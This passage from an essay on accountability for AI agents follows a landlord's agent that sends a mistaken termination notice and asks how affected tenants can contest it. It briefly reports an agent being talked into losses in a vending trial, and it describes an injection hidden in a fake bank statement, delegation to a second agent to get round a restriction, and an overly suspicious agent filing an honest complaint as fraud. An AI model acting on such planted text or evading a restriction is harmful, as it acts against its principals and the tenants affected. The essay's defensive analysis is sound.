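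The rules were fairly strict. A general statement that a human was in the loop counted only as a partial checkpoint unless the document said when the human acted and on what. Trying the same task again didn't count as recovery, since sending a second email doesn't undo the first. A feedback form with no documented review counted as partial contestability at most.

Nearly half of the documents clearly showed that agents affect third parties, but rarely offered those people a procedure. The researchers who describe how agents act seem to be working separately from those who describe how people should challenge decisions.

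How Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents partly explains the pattern. They included a document only if it described a mechanism through which an agent acts, so a high count for tool use was likely. But they also favoured detailed documents, which makes the lack of information about complaints more striking.

One primary coder assigned the ratings and no second coder independently checked them, which matters because so many are partial. If a more generous coder had changed half of the partial ratings for checkpoints, recovery and contestability to clear, and left tool use unchanged, the counts would have risen to 26, 21 and 15, still well below the 40 for tool use. The coder's judgment therefore affects the size of the gap, but probably not its direction. A keyword search found a similar gap, with an average hit rate of 0.49 for words about tools and traces and 0.11 for words about checkpoints,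 recovery and appeals, although a document can use the word "appeal" without offering one.

The audit measures which of these functions the documents describe, not how common they are in working agents, so it does not show that one agent in 63 lets people contest its actions. Researchers introducing a new test for agents, for example, have little reason to describe a complaints process. The audit does suggest that someone building an agent from public sources would find plenty of advice on tools and logs, but very little on how to handle objections from outsiders.

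### One notice, built two ways

Counting oversight functions separately can hide whether they connect, so Shi and DiFranzo follow a single action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. Their examples, assembled from public descriptions rather than real incidents, are a change to a shared codebase, a task in a company's web applications, and an airline or retail order. In the airline case, another traveller on the booking may need the same way to get a review as the customer who used the agent.

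The landlord's agent, if built the way these documents typically describe, would go through the stages as follows. Permission comes from his login and one typed sentence, which could mean "send a reminder" or "end the tenancy". The agent's action is to send the notice and the report. It keeps a trace of every step and its time, which only the landlord and the software company can read. The checkpoint is an end-of-day summary saying that the agent has dealt with one late account. For validation, the agent checks the rent account again and finds the same two payments missing. For recovery, the landlord can send another letter, but no function retracts the report. For contestation, the tenant can write to a reply address, but nobody reads the messages sent there.

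Shi and DiFranzo warn that good records can make an arrangement like this look accountable even though the records give nobody the authority to intervene. Here the landlord could use them to show an inspector how the agent made its mistake, but the tenant would still have the notice.

Now suppose the landlord and the company have built the same agent to honour the entitlement. The landlord's instruction allows the agent to send reminders. To end a tenancy or report a tenant, the agent needs separate permission that names the tenant and expires after a month. When the agent finds two payments missing, it prepares the notice and the report under one reference number but sends neither. A half-page summary for the tenant, generated from the trace, gives the reference number, the facts and the name of the person to contact.

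At the checkpoint, the agent sends that half-page to the tenant and waits a week. The tenant replies with the bank statement. To validate the statement, the manager compares it with the bank's own records, because the mistake is in the rent account. The manager finds both payments and cancels the notice. The landlord has lost a week and perhaps twenty minutes of the manager's time.

The last two stages barely apply in this case because the agent has sent nothing that anybody needs to undo. They matter for a tenant who was in hospital that week and comes home to a notice. The manager can then use the number to pause the notice and find the report, and the screening service can use it to find the landlords who bought the report. If the manager still sides with the agent, the tenant can ask for a reviewer who didn't approve the notice.

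The applicant can object only later, once the rejection arrives, because the mistake is in the screening service's records and the landlord has no reason to suspect it. The rejection would include a number, the reason, and contacts at the screening service and the landlord's office. The flat may be let before either contact replies, so a short wait before the agent lets it to someone else would help the applicant more than any record.

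### What the agent's own rules say about outsiders

Developers already publish rules about people who aren't principals, and in most of these rules they ask the model to be careful. In the Model Spec of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed preventing serious harm "to users or others" among its aims. The 2026 version, as Newsroom America reports, explains harm minimisation partly as taking account of the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and losing a home is a foreseeable consequence of a termination notice.

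Mowshowitz quotes a new rule that a model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. An agent therefore shouldn't send the tenant a notice on the guess that the tenant is fictional. Under the new version, models also shouldn't get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. If the landlord has forbidden notices for less than one month's arrears, the agent shouldn't have a second agent send one.

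OpenAI also wants a model to consider what its user might think after learning of consequences the user has overlooked. The Spec's example is a user who might later regret sending an angry email. Similarly, the agent could tell the landlord that two transfers for exactly the right rent have arrived under another flat's number. That would help the tenant, but the agent's reason for saying it would be that the landlord might regret the notice. If the landlord reads the warning and still wants to send the notice, the tenant gets no further help from this rule.

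Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should treat instructions from people who aren't its principals as information, not orders, while still showing those people consideration. This seems right for the tenant's bank statement, which is useful information.

A proposal for "Law-Following AIs", reviewed in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), would go further by having agents refuse illegal actions even when their principals ordered them. Such an agent would refuse to evict tenants unlawfully for complaining about damp. It would be less help against the mistaken notice, because an agent that treats the rent as missing would also treat the notice as lawful. The same review describes Riedl and Desai's argument that developers should train agents in disclosure and loyalty, as well as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. An agent that told people whom it worked for would meet part of the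 first requirement, though its loyalty to the landlord would do less for the tenant.

These rules govern the agent's conduct but give the tenant nothing to demand. Developers could change that by adding a modest default. When an outsider says the agent has made a mistake, the agent should give them the action's number and the responsible contact, and pass their message on. This wouldn't make the tenant a principal. It also fits OpenAI's requirement that models make mistakes visible, since a bank statement is good evidence of a mistake.

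### Would the records become surveillance?

A system that records everything an agent does also records a lot about people. To settle the dispute, the landlord's software might keep a bank statement that shows where the tenant shops and which clinic they visit. It might also log how long the manager spent on each letter. Shi and DiFranzo take this objection seriously and cite research by Chappidi and colleagues, who found that record-keeping for accountability can change how people work and increase surveillance. In Shi and DiFranzo's own audit, only nine of the 63 documents dealt clearly with privacy.

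The entitlement requires less recording than this objection implies. The company probably keeps detailed logs already, to find faults in its software, and the tenant needs only the entries about one action. The manager can check the statement, record that two payments arrived, and then delete the statement.

Deciding how long to keep records is harder. If the company deletes its logs after thirty days, an applicant who discovers the false debt in the fourth month has no evidence, but keeping everything for years could expose the financial details of thousands of people to theft. Shi and DiFranzo recommend different periods for different kinds of action, and preserving selected records once a dispute begins. The company might keep the half-page for two years and the full log for sixty days, or longer if somebody complains. Some people will still complain too late to get the full log, but that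 is probably less harmful than keeping everybody's bank statements.

Identifying the people behind agents carries another risk. Suppose a tenants' group uses an agent to ask landlords about damp without giving the group's name. A landlord who wanted to find out who runs the agent could claim that it had harmed him. *Who Owns This Agent?* reduces this risk by not requiring agents to disclose their operators continuously. The vendor could also forward the landlord's complaint to the group and let it reply, revealing its name only if the landlord shows that he has suffered serious harm. Similarly, the number on the tenant's notice shouldn't work as a password, because anyone who found the notice could then read about the tenant's rent.

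### Would anyone read the notices?

People ignore warnings they see too often. If every message about the boiler had come with a page about artificial intelligence and the right to a review, the tenant would have stopped reading long before the termination notice arrived.

The solution is to send full notices only for serious actions. In the earlier example, 500 of the company's million daily actions were as serious as ending a tenancy, so one action in 2,000 would come with a full notice. A routine message could include a single line with a number and a contact, and an agent that only reads a file wouldn't need to tell anyone. One notice can also cover several linked actions, so the tenant would get one letter about the two missing payments instead of separate letters about the notice and the report.

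A threshold like this will sometimes be wrong. A rejected enquiry may seem trivial to the company but be a family's last chance of a flat before term starts. The line at the bottom of the message lets such a family ask for the full record even though the company didn't think they would need it. The agent could send the hundred and sixty people who got no reply an automatic message saying that software had sorted the enquiries and that the flat was let.

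Nobody yet knows how well such notices would work. Shi and DiFranzo didn't test their proposals. They suggest using interviews and complaint audits to find out whether people who never used an agent receive a notice, understand it and reach the right organisation. A landlord could learn something from the simpler test of asking ten tenants to read the letter and say whom they would call.

### Could outsiders exploit the agent with false claims?

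An agent that listens to outsiders may be easy to fool. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its Claude model run a small office vending machine. Claude gave employees steep discounts when they asked and repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes at a loss. Anthropic later tried again with better models and a second agent in charge, and results in its own offices improved substantially. But at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Models have improved since then, but people have also become better at tricking them.

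The tenant's claim binds the landlord, although the objection assumes that it works as a command to the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that an agent cannot owe a duty, so the law has to place the duty on someone else, such as the deployer. A dispute therefore does not change the agent's instructions. The agent only has to record the message, give the tenant a number and pass the matter to the manager. It pauses the notice only if the landlord set that rule in advance.

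A liar can gain only a fixed delay this way. Some tenants already lie to the landlord on the telephone, and he usually still has a legal duty to answer calls.

A fraudster could also hide instructions in an attached document, such as a fake bank statement containing text that instructs the agent to mark the rent as paid. The company can limit the damage by receiving complaints through separate software that has no permission to change the rent account or withdraw notices. The manager would then make any change after checking with the bank. Nannini and colleagues want developers to enforce limits on an agent's permissions outside the language model, where the contents of a document can't alter them.

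Precautions against manipulation can also hurt honest people. An agent trained to distrust strangers may file the tenant's email as attempted fraud and never mention it to the landlord. If the tenant's only protection were the agent's good judgment, the tenant would have no further recourse. But because the landlord owes the tenant an answer, he still has to read the bank statement and reply, even if the agent classified the email as fraud.
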